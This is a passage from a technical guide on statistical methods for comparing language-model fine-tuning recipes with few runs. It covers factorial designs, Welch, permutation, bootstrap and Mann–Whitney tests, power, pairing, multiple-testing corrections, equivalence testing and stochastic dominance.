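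The learning rates are probably a more serious limit. Sengupta chose one peak rate for AdamW (0.002) and another for Muon (0.016), and did not tune them for each architecture. The gate and Gated DeltaNet both did relatively worse with Muon. They may overlap with what Muon does, or they may need a different rate from the one chosen for it. As with the LoRA variants, running more seeds could not settle this. The E contrast could reflect the number of weights as well as the routing of tokens to experts, because the experts roughly triple the total, to 161 million.

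Repeats also can't reveal a mistake that every run shares. During development, a faulty normalisation routine at certain layer widths let the model use information from the next token, which produced very low losses. Tests at smaller widths had missed the fault. Sengupta found it by changing future tokens and checking whether earlier predictions changed, then excluded the affected runs.

### Five fine-tuning factors

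For a fine-tuning study, the five factors might be the method (LoRA or full fine-tuning), the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs, and whether the training data has been filtered. The two learning rates should be multiples of each method's own best rate, such as half and double. Otherwise the runs will mostly show what is already known, that LoRA needs a higher rate. Even allowing for a tenfold difference in rates may not be enough. Alderete and colleagues did so in their conventional rates for a task of classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, and full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points. After the same learning-rate search for both methods, LoRA was ahead by 0.4. Lee and colleagues found that the best rate also depends on LoRA's rank, so a study that varies the rank needs the same precaution.

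With 32 runs, a main effect has a standard error of 2σ/√32 = 0.35σ. Two seeds for each of 16 combinations leave 16 degrees of freedom for the noise, and an effect must then be about 3.0 standard errors for 80% power. These are the smallest effects the design could detect at three levels of noise, in points:

| SD between runs | Main effect | Main effect, corrected for 15 tests | Difference of differences |
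|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (full fine-tuning, Alderete and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 (LoRA at the conventional rate, same study) | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 4.4 (three seeds of the Greek model) | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

The last row is almost the same as for the two-factor design with 32 runs in the previous section, so studying three more factors reduces precision very little. But noise is a much bigger obstacle here than it was for Sengupta, whose largest effect was 27 times the standard deviation between runs. The smallest effect that stood out in that study, 0.0052 nats, was 1.4 times the standard deviation. With the noise that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, an effect of that relative size would be 6.4 points.

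Tuning can reduce noise as well as bias. When Alderete and colleagues moved LoRA to its better learning rate, its standard deviation over 15 seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. Without that change, they would have needed about nine times as many runs to gain the same precision.

At the conventional rates, LoRA's standard deviation was five times that of full fine-tuning. By Loughin and Zhang's formula, that ratio gives a correlation of 0.92 between the errors in pairs of estimates such as the main effect of batch size and the interaction of batch size with the method. Nearly all the noise comes from the LoRA runs, so a few unlucky ones would distort both estimates together. An experimenter who sees both effects stand out should not count them as two separate findings.

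Three seeds per recipe are too few to establish that one recipe is noisier than another. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a study of a 60-million-weight model that writes database queries, reports standard deviations of 0.063 for rank-2 LoRA and 0.008 for full fine-tuning, with three seeds each. The ratio of the variances is about 69, which gives p = 0.03. But Islam found a ratio of 71 between two fine-tuning methods with three seeds each, and it fell to 1.9 with a fourth seed and 1.2 with six.

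Islam's runs also suggest that sharing seeds across combinations may not help in fine-tuning. Three runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points and six runs with different seeds had 0.25, so GPU nondeterminism alone could account for the spread. Sharing a data draw is more likely to help. If the first 16 runs use one draw and the second 16 another, any overall difference between the draws cancels in the contrasts, although the results cover only two draws.

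Using the second 16 runs for the missing combinations may be better still. Reversing every setting in the first half, called a foldover, changes the sign of all five codes and therefore of their product, so the new runs are the other half of the full factorial. Main effects and two-way interactions keep the same standard errors but lose their aliases, and a difference between the two data draws mixes only with the five-way interaction. An experimenter who fixed a stopping rule in advance can also stop after the first 16 runs if the answer is already clear.

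The drawback is that an unrepeated factorial has to estimate the noise from its higher-order interactions, as in the previous section. Stallrich, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Powerful Foldover Designs* that this estimate is too large on average if the model leaves out real interactions, whereas an estimate from repeated runs is unbiased whatever the true model. An inflated estimate could hide real effects in an experiment as precise as Sengupta's, but the omitted interactions would matter less against fine-tuning noise of two or four points. Repeating four to eight of the combinations would provide a check on the noise estimate.

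Two seeds per combination are safer when some runs fail outright. Every run enters every contrast with a weight of 2/32, so one run that ends 15 points too low shifts every contrast by 0.9 points. If the other seed for that combination scored normally, the failure is obvious, whereas in an unrepeated design it can look like a bad combination of settings.

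## Statistical tests for a few dozen runs

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares a reinforcement learning algorithm with itself, under the names "Algo1" and "Algo2". Each was trained five times, with different seeds, to control a simulated running robot. Algo1 scored higher, and a t-test gave p = 0.031.

With a 5% threshold, one comparison in 20 should produce such a false positive, so a single case is not surprising. To measure the real rate, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and compared them. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time.

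A later, larger study by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also used reinforcement learning, but a test's error rates depend on the number and distribution of the scores, not the kind of training. They ran two algorithms 192 times each and also simulated scores from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. To count false positives, they gave both groups the same centre, drew samples of various sizes and applied six tests, repeating this 1,000 times. To measure power, they shifted one group. They recommend Welch's t-test with a threshold stricter than 0.05, such as 0.01. They advise against the bootstrap below 50 runs per group and against permutation tests below 10, and suggest about 20 runs per group to detect a difference of one standard deviation.

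### Four tests on the same eight scores

The invented recipes from the first section show how the tests differ. Recipe A scored 69, 70, 72 and 73, and recipe B scored 72, 73, 75 and 76, so B's mean is 3 points higher.

**Welch's t-test** divides the difference between the means by its standard error, estimating the variance of each recipe separately:

t = (mean of B − mean of A) / √(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B)

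Here t = 3/1.29 = 2.32. The degrees of freedom come from Satterthwaite's formula, given earlier for mixed-effects models. With equal variances there are 6, the same as for the ordinary t-test, and p = 0.06. The degrees of freedom fall when one recipe is much noisier than the other. For example, Alderete and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.99 points for LoRA and 0.4 points for full fine-tuning. With five runs of each, those values give 4.3 degrees of freedom instead of 8.

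**A permutation test** pools the eight scores and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way. In 10 of the 70 divisions, the means differ by at least 3 points in either direction, so the p-value is 10/70 = 0.14.

**The Mann–Whitney test** uses only the order of the scores. B wins 14 of the 16 possible pairings of an A run with a B run, counting each tie as half a win. If the recipes were equally good, B would win eight on average. Over the same 70 divisions, a result at least this lopsided again has p = 0.14.

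**A bootstrap test** draws four scores from each group with repeats allowed, records the difference between the means, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences run from 0.75 to 5.25, which excludes zero, so the difference is significant by this test. About 0.4% of the resampled differences are zero or negative, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.007.

The same eight scores therefore give p-values from 0.007 to 0.14. The smallest, from the bootstrap, is the least trustworthy because the bootstrap understates the uncertainty, as it did with the five Indeed runs. If scores are normal, its false-positive rate at the 5% level is roughly 12% with five runs per group, 8% with ten and 6% with 20. The 2018 paper sets a minimum of 20 runs for the bootstrap, and the 2019 paper sets 50. For scores that are close to normal, 20 seems enough.

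The permutation test has the opposite limitation. If the two groups do not overlap at all, the observed division and its mirror image are the two most extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of divisions:

| Runs per group | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per recipe, a permutation test can't reach 0.05 whatever the scores. The same limits apply to the exact Mann–Whitney test.

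In their 2019 study, Colas and colleagues report that their permutation test detected a true difference of half a standard deviation 12% of the time with three runs per group and 30% of the time with two, although an exact test would never have detected it with so few runs. These rates match the chance that the two groups do not overlap, so the code probably counted only relabellings more extreme than the observed one, which gives p = 0 whenever the groups do not overlap. The warning against permutation tests below ten runs therefore probably applies to that code and not to the exact test.

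A later simulation supports this reading. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, a software package for comparing neural networks, drew normal scores 1,000 times for each of several tests. The tests were one-sided, with a threshold of 0.05, and the real difference was a third of a standard deviation:

| Test | False positives, 5 runs | False positives, 20 runs | Differences found, 5 runs | Differences found, 20 runs |
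|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 4.8% | 4.6% | 12% | 27% |
| Mann–Whitney | 5.6% | 4.7% | 13% | 25% |
| Permutation | 2.9% | 4.7% | 8% | 26% |
| Bootstrap | 8.5% | 5.8% | 20% | 29% |

With five runs, the permutation test is, if anything, too cautious. Its false-positive rate equals that of a paired test in the same study, and a paired permutation test with five pairs can't give a p-value below 1/32, or 3.1%. The package probably swaps scores within pairs, so this rate is only indirect evidence about the unpaired test. The bootstrap finds more real differences with five runs mainly because it rejects the null hypothesis too easily. By 20 runs, the choice of test hardly matters for normally distributed scores.

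### Equal means with unequal spreads

A permutation p-value is exact for the hypothesis that both recipes have the same distribution of scores, because the labels are then interchangeable. Two recipes can have the same mean but different distributions, so the p-value may not be exact for the hypothesis of equal means.

Suppose recipe A always scores 70, while recipe B's scores are distributed symmetrically around 70. With four runs each, the permutation test gives p = 0.029 whenever all four B runs land on the same side of 70. This happens 12.5% of the time, so that is the false-positive rate for a claim that the means differ. The Mann–Whitney test has the same problem. Welch's test has three degrees of freedom here and in effect tests whether B's mean differs from 70, so its false-positive rate is correct if B's scores are normal.

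Unequal group sizes can make this worse. Suppose a LoRA recipe has eight runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and full fine-tuning has 24 runs with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the true means are equal, a permutation test on the difference in means will be significant at the 5% level about 23% of the time. If the noisier recipe has the 24 runs instead, the test is almost never significant. Equal group sizes remove most of the problem in larger samples. Another remedy is to compare Welch's t, computed for every relabelling, instead of the raw differences.

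Rank tests can also disagree with the means for a legitimate reason. Suppose recipe A scores one point above B in nine runs out of ten but collapses in the tenth, scoring 20 points below it. A's mean is 1.1 points lower, but with enough runs the Mann–Whitney test will favour A because it is based on which recipe usually wins.

In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the Mann–Whitney test gave false positives more than 10% of the time at every sample size when two recipes had two-peaked scores and one spread twice as widely. When one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, its false-positive rate rose as they added runs. Welch's test was more reliable, but its false-positive rate was still around 10% in some comparisons with skewed scores, even in large samples. This is the reason for the stricter threshold of 0.01.

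### The power of Welch's test

For normal scores, Colas and colleagues found that Welch's test at the 5% level detected differences this often:

| Runs per group | Half a standard deviation | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | about 100% |

The rule that detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 20 runs per group is based on a 5% significance threshold. At the recommended 1% threshold, 20 runs per group give about 67% power, and reaching 80% takes about 25 per group.

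The power calculation and the significance test also need to be both one-sided or both two-sided. In the 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues ran a pilot of five runs each for two real variants of an algorithm, which differed by 1,382 points (p = 0.1). They calculated that ten runs each would give 81% power to detect a difference of that size. That figure fits a one-sided test, but the pilot's p-value is two-sided. With a two-sided test, ten runs each give about 70% power, and reaching 80% takes 13 each. They also warn that a five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, which in one of their examples cuts the calculated requirement from 17 runs to seven. They recommend pilots of at least 20 runs, more than most fine-tuning studies have in total. Pooling the variance over several recipes, as described for the Greek model, gives a stable estimate without such a large pilot.

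### Runs that either succeed or fail

If some runs learn the task and others collapse, the difference in means combines how often each recipe fails with how well it does otherwise. Fisher's exact test compares only the failure rates. It holds the total number of failures fixed and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven between the recipes would be by chance.

Sahu and Pandey found about three failures in ten runs of their repair for the job site. Suppose a new recipe has none in ten. Three failures can be placed among 20 runs in 1,140 ways, and in 120 of them all three fall in the old recipe's runs. If the two recipes are equally reliable, the probability of this is 120/1,140, or 0.105. Including the opposite case, where all three fall in the new recipe's runs, gives a two-sided p = 0.21. Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence that the new recipe is more reliable.

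With ten runs per condition, if one condition has no failures, the other must have at least five for the difference to reach p < 0.05 (four gives p = 0.09). If the true failure rates were 30% and zero, this would happen just 15% of the time. With 20 runs per condition, the threshold is still five failures, but the power rises to 76%.

Failure has to be defined before anyone compares the recipes, for example as a score within two points of guessing, because a cut-off chosen afterwards can usually be set to favour one recipe. Comparing the successful runs separately with Welch's test is also reasonable, but the result applies only to those runs. A recipe that turns weak runs into failures would look better on this comparison because it leaves out the failed runs.

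### What to vary and what to share

Resampling the data caused the most variance in the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, but they also measured the variance from hyperparameter tuning. They repeated each of three search methods (random search, a grid with slightly shifted ranges, and Bayesian optimisation) 20 times, with up to 200 tries per search. The choice of hyperparameters, the initial weights and the order of the data each produced about the same amount of variance.

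A study that tunes once and then runs many seeds does not average out the luck of that one search. If k runs share a source of variation that gives their scores a correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.1, 20 runs give about as much information as seven independent ones, and no number of runs can give more than ten would. In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, up to 100 runs that varied only the initial values gave an estimate no better than about two complete repetitions of tuning and training. Runs that varied everything except the hyperparameter search gave an estimate as good as two to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. Doing 100 runs this way took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours with a new search for each run. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible between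 runs, even if the search is done only once.

A comparison can still give both recipes the same draws. Run 1 of each recipe uses data draw 1 and seed 1, run 2 uses data draw 2 and seed 2, and so on. A paired t-test then works with the differences within pairs. If both recipes have standard deviation σ and the paired scores have correlation ρ, the variance of a difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

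(The paper's appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. It should be √(σ_A² + σ_B²), so the appendix overstates the benefit of pairing.)

Pairing also has a cost, because n pairs leave n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 2n − 2. The eight invented scores show both sides. Suppose the seeds match A's 69, 70, 72 and 73 with B's 73, 72, 76 and 75. The correlation is 0.8, the differences are 4, 2, 4 and 2, and the paired test gives p = 0.014. If the seeds match them with 75, 72, 76 and 73 instead, the correlation is zero. The t-value is then the same as in the unpaired test, but with three degrees of freedom instead of six, p rises from 0.06 to 0.10. Pairing lowers the difference needed for significance only if the correlation is high enough:

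| Pairs | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.06 |

Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, on the grounds that it does no harm even when it does not help. Pairing is nearly harmless with 20 pairs, but not with five.

As Islam's runs suggested, sharing a seed number may create very little correlation in fine-tuning, but sharing a data draw is more promising. On Indeed, the data draw accounted for about half of the variance between runs tested on the same screenshots, so the scores of two recipes that respond alike to a draw would have a correlation of about 0.5. On Fiverr the correlation would be about 0.2, too low to help with five pairs. The experimenter should choose between the paired and unpaired tests before seeing the scores, since picking the smaller p-value afterwards raises the false-positive rate.

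### Many effects at once

A factorial experiment with five factors produces 15 main effects and two-way interactions. If none were real and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach p < 0.05 in 54% of experiments. (Colas and colleagues describe this risk as growing linearly with the number of tests. That is a good approximation for a few tests, but for 15 it would give 75%.)

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033 here. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and never finds fewer effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

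The analysis of variance in the section on two factors gave p-values of 0.0005 for the learning rate and 0.024 each for the corpus and the interaction. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so only the learning rate passes. Holm's thresholds, applied from the smallest p-value to the largest, are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. All three effects pass, though the second p-value, 0.024, is only just below its threshold.

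The correction should cover every effect the researchers would have reported if it had been significant. In the Greek study, for example, it would have to cover all the corpora, filters and subject scores the team compared. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of the loss of statistical power, because that comparison can be tested at the full 0.05 threshold.

Correcting for multiple tests can set a threshold that a small permutation test can't reach. With five runs per group, the lowest possible p-value is 0.008, so the test can't meet a first threshold of 0.0033. With six per group, it can, because the minimum is 0.002. In a 32-run factorial, each main effect compares 16 runs with 16, so the minimum is low enough. The labels should then be shuffled only among runs with the same settings of the other factors, so that the effects of those factors don't enter the comparison.

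### Claims of no difference

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two recipes are equally good, just as it did not show that Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints were safe. For an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test then assumes that the true difference lies outside this margin unless the data give enough evidence that it lies inside.

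The usual equivalence procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −δ or lower and one against a difference of +δ or higher, where δ is the margin. If both give p < 0.05, the recipes are considered equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test is run at the 5% level.

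In the comparison of LoRA variants by Lee and colleagues, the largest gap between two methods for Gemma on mathematics was 0.52 points, with three runs per method. The 90% interval for this gap runs from about −0.4 to 1.4, which establishes equivalence within a margin of 1.5 points but not within 1 point. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, it is weak evidence if the researcher chose the margin after seeing the interval. The interval is also not adjusted for the selection of these two methods as the best and worst of five.

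Showing that two recipes score within a margin δ of each other, with 80% power, takes about 17σ²/δ² runs per recipe if the recipes are truly equal. That is about 17 runs per recipe for a margin of one standard deviation, and about 69 for half a standard deviation. For the Greek model, with σ = 4.4 points, showing that data selection changes the score by less than 2 points would take about 83 runs per recipe, and the team had one.

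### How often one recipe beats the other

Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging an improvement by P(A > B), the probability that one run of method A scores higher than one run of method B. They estimate it as the share of paired runs in which A scores higher, and calculate a 95% bootstrap interval. They count A as better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements in their five tasks.

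For normal scores with equal spread, the threshold probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 0.95 standard deviations, close to the one-standard-deviation effect that Colas and colleagues use as an example. The paper calculates that 29 runs per method are enough. This number is higher than 20 because the paper aims for 95% power instead of 80%.

In simulations with 50 runs per method, the criterion gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of the improvements that met the threshold. A common alternative, requiring the average gain to exceed a fixed amount typical of published papers, missed about 90% of them. This somewhat understates how well comparing averages can work, because the fixed amount was about two standard deviations. A t-test also compares averages, but its threshold shrinks as the number of runs grows.

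The second condition is weaker than it sounds because it requires only that the data do not rule out 0.75. With 29 pairs, A meets both conditions by winning 20 (69%). With fewer runs the interval is wider, so nearly every significant result will meet the second condition.

The bootstrap is also unreliable with only a handful of pairs. If A wins all three pairs, every resample also has three wins, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and A passes. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win all three pairs in 25% of experiments, and all five in 6% of experiments with five pairs. The share of wins is useful to report alongside a mean because it shows readers what to expect from a single run, but as a test it needs closer to 30 runs than five. It also ignores the size of the difference, as with the recipe that usually wins by one point and sometimes loses by 20.

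### Pooling over tasks and comparing whole distributions

Some benchmarks have many tasks but only a few runs per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games, for which most papers had used three or five runs per game. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small subsets of those runs to find out how much a published result might have changed with other seeds.

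The usual summary, the median over games, was very unstable. Establishing a true improvement of 25% took about 25 runs per game, and establishing one of 10% took about 100. They recommend the interquartile mean instead. To compute it, they put the scores from all games on a common scale, pool them across runs and average the middle half. They estimate its uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each game separately. The resulting confidence intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

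This works with fewer runs than an ordinary bootstrap because 26 games with ten runs each supply 260 scores. Agarwal and colleagues note that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs. The method also assumes that every score comes from a separate run, which is true when researchers fine-tune a new model for each task, as with GLUE. When they fine-tune one model and test it on 26 benchmarks, a bad run can lower all 26 scores together. Resampling each benchmark separately would then understate the uncertainty, so the bootstrap should resample whole runs. The intervals also treat the tasks as fixed, so they do not apply to claims about tasks outside the benchmark.

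The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, which protects it from a few outliers but also hides failures. A recipe that collapses in one run out of five can have almost the same interquartile mean as one that never collapses. For a recipe that someone will run only once, papers should report the failure rate next to the interquartile mean.

Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, take the opposite approach and compare the whole distributions. One recipe stochastically dominates another if it is at least as good at every rank: its worst run against the other's worst, its second worst against the second worst, and so on. This rarely holds exactly, so they use a measure of how far it fails. With equal numbers of runs, sort both sets of scores and square the gap at each rank. The violation ratio for A is then

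sum of squared gaps where A is lower / sum of all squared gaps

A ratio of 0 means A dominates, and 0.5 means a tie. The test, called almost stochastic order, adds a margin for sampling error to this ratio, and A counts as better if the total is below 0.5.

Dror and colleagues applied it to 510 earlier comparisons of neural networks that label the words of a text, for example by part of speech. They reached a decision in every comparison, while the Mann–Whitney test was significant in about 1%. However, their worked examples had 41 to 3,898 scores per model. With few runs, the test may favor neither model, because the margin raises the ratio in both directions. Their formula therefore doesn't support their statement that one model will always win unless there is an exact tie.

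Small samples also make the violation ratio itself unreliable. In the eight invented scores, B is higher at every rank, so its ratio is 0. But with four runs each, if two recipes were equally good, a particular one of them would still get a ratio of 0 one time in five. The margin is then the only protection against mistaking chance for a real difference, and it comes from a bootstrap of only four scores per recipe.

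In simulations by Ulmer and colleagues, who use a stricter cut-off of 0.2, the test gave 6% false positives with five runs and 3% with 20. With 20 runs, it detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation 15% of the time, compared with 27% for the t-test. Ulmer and colleagues still recommend the test for scores with an unusual or unknown distribution, but with 20 runs of two-peaked scores it also detected real differences less often than the t-test (15% against 35%). Their advice may be good for a few hundred runs.

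Because the test squares the gaps, rare failures can decide the result. In one of the 510 comparisons, a model trained with dropout had a higher mean (88.5 against 87.7) and a higher median than one trained without it, but its worst run scored 1.2, compared with 55.5. The test favoured the version without dropout, with a ratio of 0.03. An interquartile mean would have excluded those failures and probably favoured dropout. The choice between the two summaries depends on how much an occasional failed run matters.

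### From the design to the test

The experimenter should choose the test, the threshold and any margin before the first comparison. Running all four tests on the same eight scores and reporting the smallest p-value would make most of the error rates above meaningless. These choices suit most small fine-tuning studies:

| Design or claim | Number of runs | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Two recipes, scores on a continuous scale | 3 per recipe | Welch's t-test; list every score, and expect to detect only differences of 3 standard deviations or more |
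| The same | 4 to 10 per recipe | Welch's t-test, with an exact permutation test as a check if the groups are equal in size |
| The same | 20 or more per recipe | Welch's t-test, at 0.01 if the scores look skewed |
| Runs that succeed or fail | at least 10 per recipe, preferably 20 | Fisher's exact test on the number of failures |
| Two recipes that share data draws | at least 5 pairs | Paired t-test if a correlation above about 0.3 is likely, otherwise Welch |
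| Several factors in one experiment | 16 to 32 in total, some repeated | Analysis of variance, with Holm's correction |
| Runs tested on the same items, some missing | at least 3 per recipe | Mixed-effects model with a run effect |
| No important difference between recipes | about 17 per recipe for a margin of one standard deviation | 90% interval inside a margin fixed in advance |
| Many tasks, with separate runs for each | about 10 per task | Interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap, plus the failure rate |
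| Which recipe usually wins | about 30 per recipe | Share of wins, with an interval |
| Whole distributions of scores | hundreds per recipe | Almost stochastic order |
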